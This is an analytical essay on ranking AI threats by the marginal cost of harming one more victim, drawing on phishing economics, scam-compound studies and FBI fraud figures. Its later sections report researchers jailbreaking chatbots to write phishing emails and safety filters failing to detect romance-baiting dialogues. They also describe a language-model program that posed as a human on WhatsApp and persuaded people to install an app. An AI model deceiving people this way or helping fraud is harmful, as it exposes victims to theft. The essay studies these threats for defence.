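# Marginal cost per additional victim as a way to rank AI threats

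## What marginal cost per victim means and why it is used to rank threats

The marginal cost per additional victim is what an attacker pays to harm one more person or organisation once an operation is already running. The term applies an idea from economics, the cost of producing one more unit, to crime and computer security. Some analysts of artificial intelligence (AI) use it to decide which threats deserve attention first. They reason that if AI makes each additional victim cheap to attack, the threats that grow most are those that can reach many people. Others rank threats by how bad the worst outcome could be.

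A burglar has to visit and watch each house, find a way in and out, and risk being seen by a neighbour. Practice helps a little, but the hundredth burglary takes about as much time and carries about as much risk as the first. Someone sending a mass email has to get addresses, a message and servers, but adding more recipients after that takes little extra time or money. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* (2010), a report on a talk by Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research, described the extra time and money needed to send ten million phishing emails instead of five million as "negligible". (Phishing is the use of deceptive messages to get people to hand over passwords or money.) Herley calls such attacks scalable because their total cost grows much more slowly than the number of people attacked. An attacker who has to spend effort on each person must be choosy. In *The Plight of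 the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, the paper behind the talk, Herley uses this to explain that so many careless internet users come to no harm because they are not worth the effort of attacking.

### The terms

How much these costs matter depends on the attacker. A threat model describes the attacker's goals, budget, skills and targets. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) assume a capable cybercrime group, like those that already run large phishing campaigns or ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays). The group has limited money and human time and wants to maximize profit, so it looks for attacks that are cheap to run and hit as many profitable targets as possible. Marginal cost per victim is nearly all that matters to this group, but it hardly matters to a state that wants to read one minister's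 messages, because the state has no additional victims to attack.

Carlini and colleagues reduce the group's decision to one line of arithmetic:

value of an attack = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the weakness and building the tool

The last term is the fixed cost, which the attacker must pay before reaching the first victim, however many follow. The marginal cost is inside the first bracket, where it reduces the profit on each victim. An operation's reach is the number of people it can affect. The formula explains why criminals prefer to attack popular software. Breaking into an application with 10,000 users is probably much cheaper than breaking into one with 10 million, but it is not a thousand times cheaper, so the small application is rarely worth the work.

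The question of cost per victim arises with both misuse, where a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm, and autonomous agents, which are AI systems that carry out many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes the ability to delegate tasks to other agents in its definition of autonomous agents. Delegation affects reach because one agent can set many others to work. A criminal may use an agent as a tool, or an agent may do harm that nobody asked for.

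Severity is the size of the harm done by one event. Expected harm is the sum of the harm of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. Dangers can rank very differently on the two measures. For example, a fraud that is certain to cost a million people $100 each and an accident with a one-in-a-thousand chance of costing $100 billion both have an expected harm of $100 million. By severity, the accident is a thousand times worse if the fraud counts as one event, or a billion times worse if each $100 loss counts as a separate event.

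"Marginal" also has another meaning in AI policy. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "marginal risk" to mean the risk that releasing a model adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. A new model could make the cost of each additional victim very low and still add little marginal risk, if earlier tools had already made that cost nearly as low.

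### A message, an attempt and a victim

People often claim that AI has brought the cost of crime close to zero. For instance, the payments-industry outlet PYMNTS described the cost of running a convincing fraud campaign as "near zero" in *AI Wrote the Perfect Scam and Now Fights It*. Such claims are usually true of the cost per message, but that doesn't mean they are true of the cost per victim.

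A message is one text or call, which a language model can write for very little money. An attempt is one try at harming one target, and it may take research, a fake website and a week of replies. A victim is someone the attacker has harmed. The attacker also pays for the attempts that fail, so the cost per victim is at least the cost per attempt divided by the share of attempts that succeed. Suppose an attempt costs one cent and one in 10,000 works. Each victim then costs $100, not counting the cost of collecting the money. If attempts become ten times cheaper but people become warier and the success rate falls to a tenth of what it was, the cost per victim is still $100.

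Research on phishing has moved towards this distinction. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) analyses costs and benefits for the attacker. It treats the cost of scaling an attack to 112 recipients as negligible, which is a reasonable assumption about recipients, and then calculates how much each success would have to bring in. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) splits the expected revenue from one target into three factors: the money a successful attack would yield, the chance that the target clicks the link, and the chance that a click turns into money. An experiment that records clicks measures the second factor but not the third.

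*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines "volume uplift" as the number of attackers times the attempts each one makes with AI, divided by the same product without AI. Uplift is whatever an AI system adds to an attacker's ability beyond the tools already available. This ratio measures growth in attempted attacks, which would equal growth in victims only if the success rate stayed constant, and there is some reason to think it would not. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) assumes that AI draws less skilled people into the most demanding kinds of intrusion, where most of them fail. In that model, the added attempts on hard targets succeed less often than the old ones did, so attempts on those targets grow faster than victims, even though AI raises the success rate in easier kinds of attack.

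### Crimes against many people at once

Legal scholars and criminologists were writing about the move from one victim to many long before language models. In *Toward a Criminal Law for Cyberspace*, Susan Brenner (2004) started with crime in the physical world, where offender and victim are near each other, the offender runs physical risks, and offences cluster in certain places. Such crime is also mostly one-to-one. A pickpocket empties one pocket at a time and an arsonist sets fire to one building at a time, so even a prolific offender harms people one after another.

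Brenner argues that what she calls the model of law enforcement, meaning criminal law and police practice together, assumes one offender and one victim. She calls this one-to-one pattern "more a default than an absolute". Gangs have committed crimes against single victims for centuries, but one offender rarely had many victims before modern technology. A forger in 1750, for example, had to make a new document by hand for each target.

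The assumption matters because police mostly wait for a report and then investigate, which works only while there are few enough reports to handle. Brenner imagines a society of 10 million people with 300,000 active offenders. Each offender can commit only so many crimes in a week, and serious crimes take longest, so the total stays manageable. What Brenner calls "automated crime" breaks the link between the number of offenders and the number of crimes, because an offender can start the process and do other things while the software finishes it. Police forces with enough staff for physical crime then have to deal with automated crime as well. Brenner left open whether one person who uses the right technology to victimise 5,000 people has committed one crime or 5,000. Anyone who ranks threats by the severity of single events has to answer that question, as the $100 fraud example shows.

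In *Situating the Police in Cyberspace*, the British criminologist David Wall pointed out that a robber who wanted £1 million once had to assemble a team and rob a bank, but one person could now, at least in principle, take £1 from each of a million people. Police have little reason to investigate the theft of £1. Wall (2007), in *Policing Cybercrimes*, called this the "de minimis trap", after the legal maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. Local forces decide case by case how to spend their limited money, and no single case justifies the expense, although the combined losses are large. When Wall looked through one force's databases, he found that most of the internet-related offences people had reported were minor frauds on which the police took no further action.

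Wall's point also means that marginal cost should include the risk of arrest. Every burglary adds to the burglar's chance of arrest, but if nobody investigates a £1 theft, the millionth one adds almost nothing to the thief's. The risk per victim then falls along with the expense. The trap depends partly on how fraud reports are recorded, though. Wall's revised text describes a British bureau that pools reports from the whole country, revealing the true scale of what look like local problems. The cybercrime researcher Alice Hutchings said in evidence to the UK Parliament that the vast majority of online frauds still involve very small sums at very high volume.

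### Two ways of ranking AI threats

The scale-based framing applies this thinking to AI. It holds that AI's biggest effect is on how cheaply people can be reached, and that the resulting harm is already visible. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who was moving from Google to the AI company Anthropic at the time of writing, probably makes the first claim most fully in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (2025). Carlini expects attacks to become more damaging because they scale, even where they require no great intelligence. A human attacker needs hours or days of research to write a convincing email to one person, so only rich targets are worth the effort. A model might do the same work for a small fraction of the cost. Carlini also applies the argument beyond crime, to surveillance, job losses and AI systems whose small mistakes add up to something massive.

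There is rough evidence for the second part. Malicious use makes up over 22% of the harms recorded in a public database of AI incidents, according to *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), but only 17% of the risks that researchers list and 4% of those that developers list. Developers seem to be underrating it. But an incident database counts cases without measuring the damage in each, and it includes only what people notice and report. Bengio and colleagues consider the use of AI in scams and blackmail well documented, but find that there is still limited systematic data on how common and serious it is.

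No one appears to have published a defense of the much stronger thesis that marginal cost per victim should dominate the ranking of AI threats. Carlini does not hold this view. He considers some of the dangers on his list more likely than human extinction, but he places extinction on the same spectrum and wants the people who worry about either to stop fighting each other. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which sorts opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, records four speakers who see the amplification of social and economic harms as the real danger and catastrophe as speculative or far off. They go further than Carlini, but the harms they mean include unemployment and inequality, and their argument does not involve the cost per victim. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh objects to letting a single extreme scenario dominate the discussion of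 safety and argues for a broader agenda, but does not argue that the harms that are cheapest to inflict should come first.

The severity-based framing puts rare and irreversible events first. A society can compensate fraud victims and learn from repeated cases how to prevent more, but it can't learn this way from an event that destroys much of it. Waiting for proof is also a worse policy for such events, because the proof may come only with the catastrophe itself. Bengio and colleagues describe a milder form of this problem as an "evidence dilemma", in which early action may entrench measures that do not work and late action may leave people exposed. European law partly reflects the same priority. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), it requires providers of the most capable models to plan for harms that are unlikely but would be severe.

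Many experts share the emphasis. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks over three rounds, in which participants saw one another's anonymous reasons and could revise their answers. They rated dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation and false information as the five most severe risks, and fraud was not among them. These ratings are beliefs, not measured frequencies, as the study notes, and they are weaker evidence against the scale-based view than they look. The experts assigned probabilities to levels of harm from negligible to catastrophic, so the result is closer to a ranking by expected harm than by worst case. The weapons and cyberattacks category also includes cheaper malware, and "catastrophic" includes financial losses above $100 billion.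 The FBI put internet crime losses, with or without AI involvement, at $20.9 billion for 2025, as PYMNTS reported, so five such years would exceed that threshold if the losses were added together.

Expected harm accounts for both how cheap a threat is to carry out and how severe it is. Saeri and colleagues cite ISO 31000, an international risk management standard that advises organisations to rank risks by impact weighted by likelihood. For cyberattacks, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* multiplies the number of additional attempts by their success rate and by the harm of each success. A lower cost raises the result by allowing more attempts.

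Such a sum treats each harm as separate, so it may miss the effects of harms that interact. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes an "accumulative" hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions wear down a society's resilience until an event triggers an irreversible collapse. If so, cheap, widespread harm would be one route to the rare catastrophe. How such a scenario would unfold remains uncertain.

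## The cost of one more victim, taken apart

Harming one more person involves several costs, and AI does not reduce them all equally. The attacker has to find someone worth attacking, make the attempt, pay for the attempts that fail and turn each success into money. Herley worked out these economics in papers from 2010, 2012 and 2014, before language models could write a convincing email. Some of the prices are out of date, but most of the reasoning still holds.

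### When an attack is scalable

Herley's test for a scalable attack is what happens to the total cost when the number of people attacked doubles. Herley, in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2014), writes the condition as

C(2N) ≪ 2 × C(N)

where C(N) is the cost of attacking N people and ≪ means "is much less than". Mass phishing passes the test. So do viruses, and so do web pages that infect visitors through a flaw in their browser.

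Most types of attack fail this test because they require some effort for each target, so the total cost grows with the number of targets. Someone who wants to read a password over its owner's shoulder has to stand nearby, and getting close to a million people costs far more than getting close to one. Guessing a password from a pet's name requires finding out the name. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), which Herley wrote with a colleague, concedes that a dog's name may open the occasional bank account, but points out that learning the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

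Herley also counted spear phishing, which uses information about the target, as non-scalable, because researching each target costs far more than sending a spam email. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* cites a documented spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. If the campaign only broke even, each email cost about 0.0008 cents. For the same money, an attacker who spent an hour of minimum-wage work on each target could attack 386 people. In one experiment, personalised phishing emails succeeded 4.5 times as often as generic ones (72% against 16%). Even that improvement would have justified spending only two or three thousandths of a cent more on each of the spammer's emails, which is too little to pay for researching a stranger.

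Language models have made that research much cheaper. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues tested automated spear phishing as part of a university's security training, with about 7,700 recipients (*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, 2026). Their software searched the web for each email address, condensed the results into a profile and wrote a message to fit. It produced 4,010 emails for about $120, or 3 cents each. Of the people who received one, 10.0% clicked the link, compared with about 4% for generic phishing emails. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) puts the cost of the writing alone at $0.002 to $0.004 per email.

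The researchers also wrote 100 spear-phishing emails by hand, which took nearly 12 hours and got clicks from 24.2% of recipients. At a wage of $10 an hour, those 100 emails would have cost $120 too. The software was therefore about 40 times cheaper per email but only about 17 times cheaper per click, because recipients clicked on its emails less often. The experiment stopped at the click, so we can't calculate the cost per victim from it.

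Three cents per email is still over a thousand times more than the old spammer could have afforded to add. Sending 100 personalised emails costs $3 and brings about six more clicks than sending generic ones, so personalising pays only if a click is worth more than about 50 cents on average. A click is easily worth that to someone trying to get into a company's network, but not to the spammer, who earned $2,800 from 350 million messages.

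On a strict reading of the test, spear phishing has not become scalable, since Herley holds that any cost that rises in proportion to the number of targets makes the condition impossible to meet. In practice, it depends on the size of the operation. If an attack costs $10,000 to set up and 5 cents per attempt, going from 10,000 attempts to 20,000 raises the total from $10,500 to $11,000, an increase of less than 5%. Going from 10 million to 20 million nearly doubles the total, from $510,000 to $1,010,000, so the attack is no longer scalable at that size. At $5 per attempt, even the smaller expansion would raise the total from $60,000 to $110,000. Cheaper attempts therefore let an attack grow much larger before its costs start to rise in step with its targets.

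### Why the cost never reaches zero

Herley argues that the cost of cybercrime to attackers, though commonly treated as too small to matter, is never zero and is "the principal brake on attacker effort". If an attack cost nothing, attackers would hit every target all the time, and spam would swamp all other internet traffic. Software that finds victims needs equipment and setup, and a script that finds dozens of victims today may not find dozens more tomorrow.

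Herley also argues that access to an account doesn't guarantee a thief the money, because banks reverse fraudulent transfers when they discover them. Thieves therefore recruit money mules, who accept a transfer, often without knowing where it came from, and send the money on by a route the bank can't reverse. Each mule can accept only one or two transfers before they start to bounce. Since passwords are easy to steal in bulk and mules are hard to find, the supply of mules limits how much thieves can steal. Herley thinks this explains anecdotal reports that stolen bank logins sell for fractions of a penny per dollar.

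These arguments are convincing that cost is above zero, but less convincing that it is the main thing holding attackers back. Filters and bank controls also limit attackers, though partly by making success rarer and collection more expensive, which Herley's scheme counts as cost. The risk of prison is harder to fit into that scheme. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), Herley assumes that internet attackers run a negligible risk of arrest. The analysis also covers only attackers who want money.

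### A formula for the cost per victim

The pieces fit into one line:

cost per victim = (cost per attempt ÷ success rate) + cost of collecting the gain

As before, the first term spreads the cost of failed attempts over the successes. The second is the cost of turning a success into money the attacker can keep, such as a money mule's fee.

In an invented example, a fraud succeeds in 0.5% of attempts (one in 200), yields $1,000 per victim and has a collection cost of $400. AI cuts the cost of an attempt from $5 to 5 cents and changes nothing else.

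| | $5 per attempt | 5 cents per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of 200 attempts | $1,000 | $10 |
| Cost of collecting the gain | $400 | $400 |
| Cost per victim | $1,400 | $410 |
| Profit per victim | −$400 | $590 |

Attempts have become 100 times cheaper, but the cost per victim has fallen only about 3.4-fold, so the first figure would badly overstate AI's effect on this fraud. The smaller change still matters a great deal, because it turns a $400 loss on each victim into a $590 profit. If the fraud cost $59,000 to set up, the attacker would recover that after 100 victims.

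Collection now makes up almost 98% of the cost per victim. Another hundredfold cut in the cost of attempts would save less than $10, so this attacker would gain little from further progress in writing messages or holding conversations, and more from a cheaper way to move money. By contrast, an attacker who only wants to deface a website or publish private files has succeeded on getting in, as Herley notes, and has nothing to collect. The cost per victim then falls the full hundredfold, from $1,000 to $10.

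The formula also implies that making people warier adds less to the fraudster's cost per victim when attempts are cheap. When attempts cost $5, halving the success rate raises the cost per victim from $1,400 to $2,400. When they cost 5 cents, halving it raises the cost only from $410 to $420. At that price, wariness alone would make the fraud unprofitable again only if the success rate fell from one in 200 to below one in 12,000. Raising the cost of collection by $590 would also remove the profit.

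None of these numbers would stay fixed for long in a real market. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley argues that scalable attacks turn whatever they steal into a commodity. When many attackers can harvest bank logins, there are more logins than mules to empty the accounts, and the value of each login falls. As newcomers compete for the same victims and mules, attackers will probably lose some of what AI saves them on attempts.

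### Choosing whom to attack

Attackers can raise their success rate by choosing their targets. Herley calls a target viable if the attack would work on them and the attacker could then get at the money. Rich people are not necessarily viable. Everyone knows who the richest people in the world are, but attacking them is not a reliable way to make money.

Suppose one person in 10,000 is viable. An attempt costs $30 and a success brings in $600 after collection, so the attacker breaks even if one attempt in 20 succeeds. Attempts at random would succeed only once in 10,000. The attacker therefore needs some observable sign, or a combination of signs, that picks out people who are 500 times likelier than average to be viable. Herley gets this from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. When viable targets are rare, it comes to approximately

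chance that a person with the sign is viable ≈ share of people who are viable × (how common the sign is among viable people ÷ how common it is among everyone else)

With one in 10,000 as the share, the ratio in brackets has to be 500 to bring the chance up to one in 20.

That requirement is hard for a sign to meet. Herley compares it with medical tests, which have decades of research behind them. Mammograms give a positive result for about 94% of the people who have the disease and 6.5% of those who don't, a ratio of about 14.5. For appendicitis diagnoses that lead to surgery, the ratio is about 7.8. An attacker can raise the ratio by targeting only the surest prospects, but then misses most of the viable people. The problem is also circular, because learning what viable people look like takes a large collection of past victims, which the attacker lacks.

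If attempts become 100 times cheaper, at 30 cents each, the attacker breaks even with one success in 2,000, and the factor falls from 500 to 5. Signs as crude as a postcode, an age or a job might then be enough to choose targets. At 5 cents, the price in the earlier fraud, the attacker needs only one success in 12,000. Since one person in 10,000 is viable, the attacker can profit by attacking everyone. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) similarly predicts that, with AI agents, attackers who care about total profit across many victims can tolerate low success rates, and more easily as models become cheaper to run.

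Cheap attempts also limit how much an attacker loses to bad luck. Herley considers an attack that returns 1,000 times its cost when it works and succeeds about once in 1,000 tries. An attacker has a 37% chance of finding no victim in the first 1,000 attempts. At $20 each, the attacker would lose $20,000 without knowing whether the cause was a bad plan or bad luck. Attackers with small budgets therefore have to be much choosier than the average return would require, and may insist on something like one success in 20. At 20 cents an attempt, the same 1,000 failures would cost $200.

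The effect on the number of victims can be calculated from an example in the same paper. Herley assumes an attacker who, given one random viable person and one random non-viable person, ranks the viable one higher 90% of the time. A success yields nine times the cost of an attempt. If 10% of people are viable, the attacker profits most by attacking about 82% of those viable people. If only 1% are viable, the attacker profits most by attacking 34% of them. A tenfold drop in viable people therefore reduces the number of victims 24-fold. If attempts then become ten times cheaper and the attacker ranks people just as accurately, the most profitable plan reaches about 80% of viable people, which more than doubles the number of victims.

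AI might also improve the signs by reading what people post about themselves. Czybik and colleagues found mixed evidence for this. Personalised emails did better than generic ones, but people with the most public information were significantly less likely to click than people with little or a moderate amount of it. They found that longer profiles led the models to paraphrase and drift off the subject, which made the emails less specific. Models stronger than the small ones they ran might not have this problem.

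### Why scammers say they are from Nigeria

Herley's best-known application of this is to the emails that offer a share of a stolen West African fortune. Of the emails collected on one website, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and 34% named another West African country. This looks foolish, since Nigeria is the country people most associate with the scam, and a writer who can invent corrupt officials and secret deposit boxes could surely name a different one.

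Herley's explanation is that sending the email costs almost nothing, but every reply starts a long correspondence that a person has to conduct. If somebody writes back for two weeks and then gets suspicious, the scammer has done that work for nothing. The scammer therefore wants replies only from people gullible enough to end up sending money, and an absurd story puts off nearly everyone else. A more believable email would draw replies from more people who would pay, but also from so many who wouldn't that profit would fall.

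The evidence for this explanation is thin. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* argues that Herley counts the emails people send without knowing which ones make money. Most of the Nigerian emails might come from beginners who rarely succeed. The format could also have spread by imitation, as friends and relatives copied the first successful scammers. And a scammer who really is in Nigeria can more easily supply local documents, or an accomplice to play the minister when a victim flies in to check. A good test would be whether many scammers elsewhere pretend to be Nigerian. The calculation about viable targets doesn't depend on this example, so it would be unaffected if imitation were the real reason.

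If Herley is right, the absurd story helps scammers only while talking to each target takes a lot of work. *LLMs and Phishing*, a 2023 Schneier on Security essay co-written by Barath Raghavan, predicted that language models would take over these conversations, letting one scammer with a laptop run hundreds or thousands of scams at once. Scammers could then handle replies from doubters and would have a reason to tell more believable stories. Better stories alone wouldn't prove this explanation, though, because language models also make it easier to write well.

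### Where marginal cost enters expected harm

The cost per victim tells an attacker whether to go on. To rank threats by expected harm, we need a different calculation:

expected harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × success rate × harm per success

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* builds its models from these four factors and finds that no single factor accounts for most of the risk AI adds. Marginal cost isn't one of the factors, and the similar equation in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* has no term for it either. Marginal cost matters because it affects the factors, mainly by changing how many attempts attackers make and whom they target.

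At $1,400 per victim, the invented fraud loses money, so nobody who wants a profit attempts it and it does no harm. At $410, suppose 100 attackers take it up and each can find enough mules to collect from 50 victims a year. With a success rate of 0.5%, each attacker makes 10,000 attempts. Expected harm is then 100 × 10,000 × 0.005 × $1,000, or $5 million a year. If the cost of an attempt falls tenfold again, to half a cent, the cost per victim falls only from $410 to $401. The mules still limit each attacker to 50 victims, so expected harm stays at $5 million. A fall in marginal cost can therefore add a great deal of harm when it makes an attack profitable, but almost none when the attack is already profitable.

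Lower costs also change who gets hurt. When a victim costs $1,400, the attacker can profit only from people who have more than $1,400 to lose. At $410, people with $500 in the bank become worth attacking. The number of victims in the formula rises, but the average loss may fall. The success rate can fall too. In Herley's example with 1% of people viable, making attempts ten times cheaper multiplies the number of people attacked by about eleven, but the success rate drops from about 21% to under 5%, so the number of victims increases only about 2.4-fold.

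The formula can also err in the other direction, because it leaves out the people the attack fails on. Mass attacks take up their time and attention, and somebody has to pay for the filters. Spam is the clearest case. Herley cites a detailed study that put the revenue of all the world's spammers at only tens of millions of dollars a year, which would place spam near the bottom of any ranking by money stolen. But Herley thinks it reasonable to argue that mass attacks do many times more harm to people who never fall for them than the attackers gain from those who do.

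## Fraud and the cost of conversation and of collecting the money

Fraud is a good test of the claim that AI makes each additional victim nearly free, because language models can do much of the work that fraudsters used to pay people to do. Cryptocurrency investment fraud cost Americans more than any other kind of fraud in 2025. Victims reported losing $7.2 billion to it, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). These scams often take weeks of conversation, so cheaper conversation should affect them more than most other frauds.

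### The steps of a romance-baiting scam

In romance-baiting, a scammer befriends or courts someone online and then steers them into a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from such operations in Southeast Asia and five victims. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly trafficking survivors. The others included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

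Workers first contact people at random with "wrong number" texts, or through dating and social media profiles that often cost $70 to $100 to set up with bought identities. They ask early on about the person's job, family and investment experience, and drop anyone who seems poor, sceptical or slow to reply. The answers help the gangs judge who is worth attacking, which Herley's attacker had to guess.

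The worker then messages the target every day for weeks or months, following a script to play someone rich and attractive, and gradually brings up investing. Once the target trusts this persona, the worker has to hand the conversation to a senior colleague, who gets the target to put money into a fake trading platform. One worker had heard that a copy of such a platform costs a little over $200. The victim sees early gains and can often withdraw some real money, which makes the platform look genuine. The gang then presses for larger sums, invents fees when the victim tries to withdraw, and launders the proceeds through a chain of transactions.

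| Step | Who did the work | What AI now does | What still costs money per victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and contacting targets | Low-level workers | Writes some opening messages | Accounts, identities, advertising |
| Weeks of conversation | Low-level workers | Translates, polishes and drafts replies | Labour or model use, including on people who never pay |
| Persuading the victim to pay | Senior staff | Drafts and translates some messages | Senior staff's time, early payouts |
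| Collecting and laundering | Launderers and account holders | Little that insiders reported | Bank accounts, launderers' fees, frozen transfers |

In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff did the first two steps. If AI did all their work for free, the division would still need the other 39 people, so the number of staff per victim would fall less than eightfold. This limit is rough because some of the 39 supervise workers who would no longer be there, but a gang with ten times as many victims would also need more people who can get them to pay.

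Gressel and colleagues asked 34 insiders about AI from late 2024 onwards, and all of them said their operations used ChatGPT every day. Workers pasted in a victim's messages to get a draft reply, or had it translate their own drafts. Trials in which one worker used a model to answer several victims at once were much less common, and nobody reported a model handling the whole conversation stage. The main reason insiders gave was that trafficked labour was still cheaper than the models. Model prices have been falling, so that may no longer be true.

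### Experiments on getting a click

The first step has more experimental evidence than any other. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) tested personalised emails on 101 people from in and around universities. It is the journal version of a 2024 preprint, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, and the models it used date from that year. The researchers' software searched the web for each participant, compiled a profile and wrote an email to fit. Of the people who received generic phishing emails, 12% clicked. The rate was 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for emails by the software and 56% for emails the software wrote with human help.

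The software and the experts tied, but with about 25 people in each group, the true difference could be as large as 20 percentage points in either direction. The participants had told the researchers where they worked or studied and in what field, which made them easy to find online. They were also expecting marketing emails. In Czybik and colleagues' much larger test, which used smaller models, people clicked on automated emails less than half as often as on handwritten ones.

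Heiding and colleagues also calculate that automation makes large phishing campaigns up to 50 times more profitable. That ratio depends heavily on the initial profit, since a profit close to zero can grow fiftyfold and still be small. They cite an earlier simulation in which phishing paid so badly that only strongly risk-seeking people would take it up.

Heiding also worked with the news agency Reuters on a test with older people, which *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) describes in full. They got chatbots to write phishing emails, including one that offered free coffee at a charity event, and sent 268 emails to 108 volunteers from two seniors' groups in California. Twelve people clicked on a link. That is 11% of the volunteers but only 4.5% of the emails, since most people received more than one. Five of the nine different emails tested drew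 clicks, according to Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam*.

Reuters claimed, in a report reprinted by the insurance publication Carrier Management (2025), that chatbots are "slashing the money and time needed to perpetrate scams". That is plausible for the writing, but the test had no emails by human scammers to compare with, so it doesn't show how much AI added. Heiding and Lermen call the people who clicked "compromised", though no one lost any money in the test. One of those who clicked, a retired physician of 85, had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the payment.

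### An experiment on a week of conversation

Gressel and colleagues tested the conversation stage directly. For seven days, 22 participants, mostly from a university community, chatted on WhatsApp with two partners, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. They believed both partners were people, but one was a program built on two language models, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o. The program split long replies into short messages, added typos and delays, kept summaries of earlier days, and restarted the conversation after long silences. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The program persuaded 10 participants (46%), and the human partners persuaded 4 (18%). Participants also reported more trust in the program and sent it at least 70% of their messages.

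The result probably overstates the program's advantage over real scammers. The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, who took part as one of their regular work duties. Real scammers have months of practice, and many face violence if they miss their quotas. The program and the humans also recommended different apps, one a puzzle game and the other a productivity tool, which may explain some of the gap. Because participants had agreed to keep talking, the experiment couldn't measure how many people would have ignored the first message or given up after two days.

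Even so, the program kept up a friendship for a week with people who weren't expecting a machine. When the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. The researchers attributed this to hindsight. Few participants had voiced doubts during the week, and nearly all of those had then dismissed them.

Developers' filters did little to make such conversations harder. Gressel and colleagues ran three of them on 250 artificial romance-baiting dialogues that stopped before any request for money and so contained little except friendliness. None of the three correctly identified any of the dialogues, though one, Meta's Llama Guard 3, caught 98% of a comparison set of tax scams.

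### How much fraud involves AI

In 2025 IC3 received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. That is 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of all losses. The share differs a good deal between types of fraud. (In business email compromise, criminals pose as a boss or supplier to get a company to send money.)

| Type of crime | All reported losses | Losses in AI-related complaints | AI-related share |
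|---|---|---|---|
| All types | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |
| Investment fraud | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3.0 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2.1 billion | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and similar scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |

These shares are almost certainly too low. The FBI itself thinks many victims of investment scams don't realise how far AI was involved. All 34 insiders Gressel and colleagues asked described daily use of AI. They are not a representative sample, but their answers make a true figure of 2% for romance scams seem implausible.

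Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) avoids some of the reporting problem by surveying 5,173 American adults, including people who never complained to anyone. Respondents thought the scammer had used AI or a deepfake (a realistic fake image, video or voice) in 12% of the scams they described. This too is probably an undercount, because victims may find AI hard to detect, as Gallup acknowledges. Gallup estimates that scammers took $68 billion from 15.1 million adults in 2025, more than three times the losses reported to the FBI for all internet crime.

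None of these figures measures uplift. A scam worker who polishes a message with ChatGPT might have stolen the same money without it, so even an accurate count of scams that use AI would not show how many of them AI made possible.

Trends are a little more informative. If AI had cut the cost of each additional victim to almost nothing, we would expect a surge in the crimes that depend most on writing. Complaints of phishing and spoofing fell from about 299,000 in 2023 to 192,000 in 2025. Complaints of business email compromise rose by 15%, and losses by only 3%. For investment fraud, which takes much more conversation, complaints grew by 84% and losses by 89%. AI may have contributed to that growth, but so may the spread of scam compounds and cryptocurrency.

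### Advertising and competition for victims

A scammer who can hold conversations cheaply still has to find people to talk to. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network, probably in Cambodia, that the company calls "Date Bait". The scammers bought social media ads aimed at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The ads led to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist and sent the men on to the messaging app Telegram. There, human workers using ChatGPT wrote some of the replies, and others were automated. A "mentor" then pressed each man to complete a series of "tasks", each requiring a larger payment.

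OpenAI thinks the targeted ads were a main reason people engaged with the scam. It also thinks that how a scam reaches people plays a significant part in its success, regardless of how much AI it uses. The scammers' status reports also listed the staff assigned to each victim, so the operation was still far from fully automated.

OpenAI gives no prices for the ads. If, hypothetically, a click cost 20 cents and one in 1,000 people who clicked eventually paid, advertising alone would cost $200 per victim. A more persuasive chatbot would lower that figure by getting more of those people to pay, but cheaper writing would not. Where platforms sell ads by auction, scammers targeting the same men also bid up the price, so some of the money AI saves them on conversation goes to the platform.

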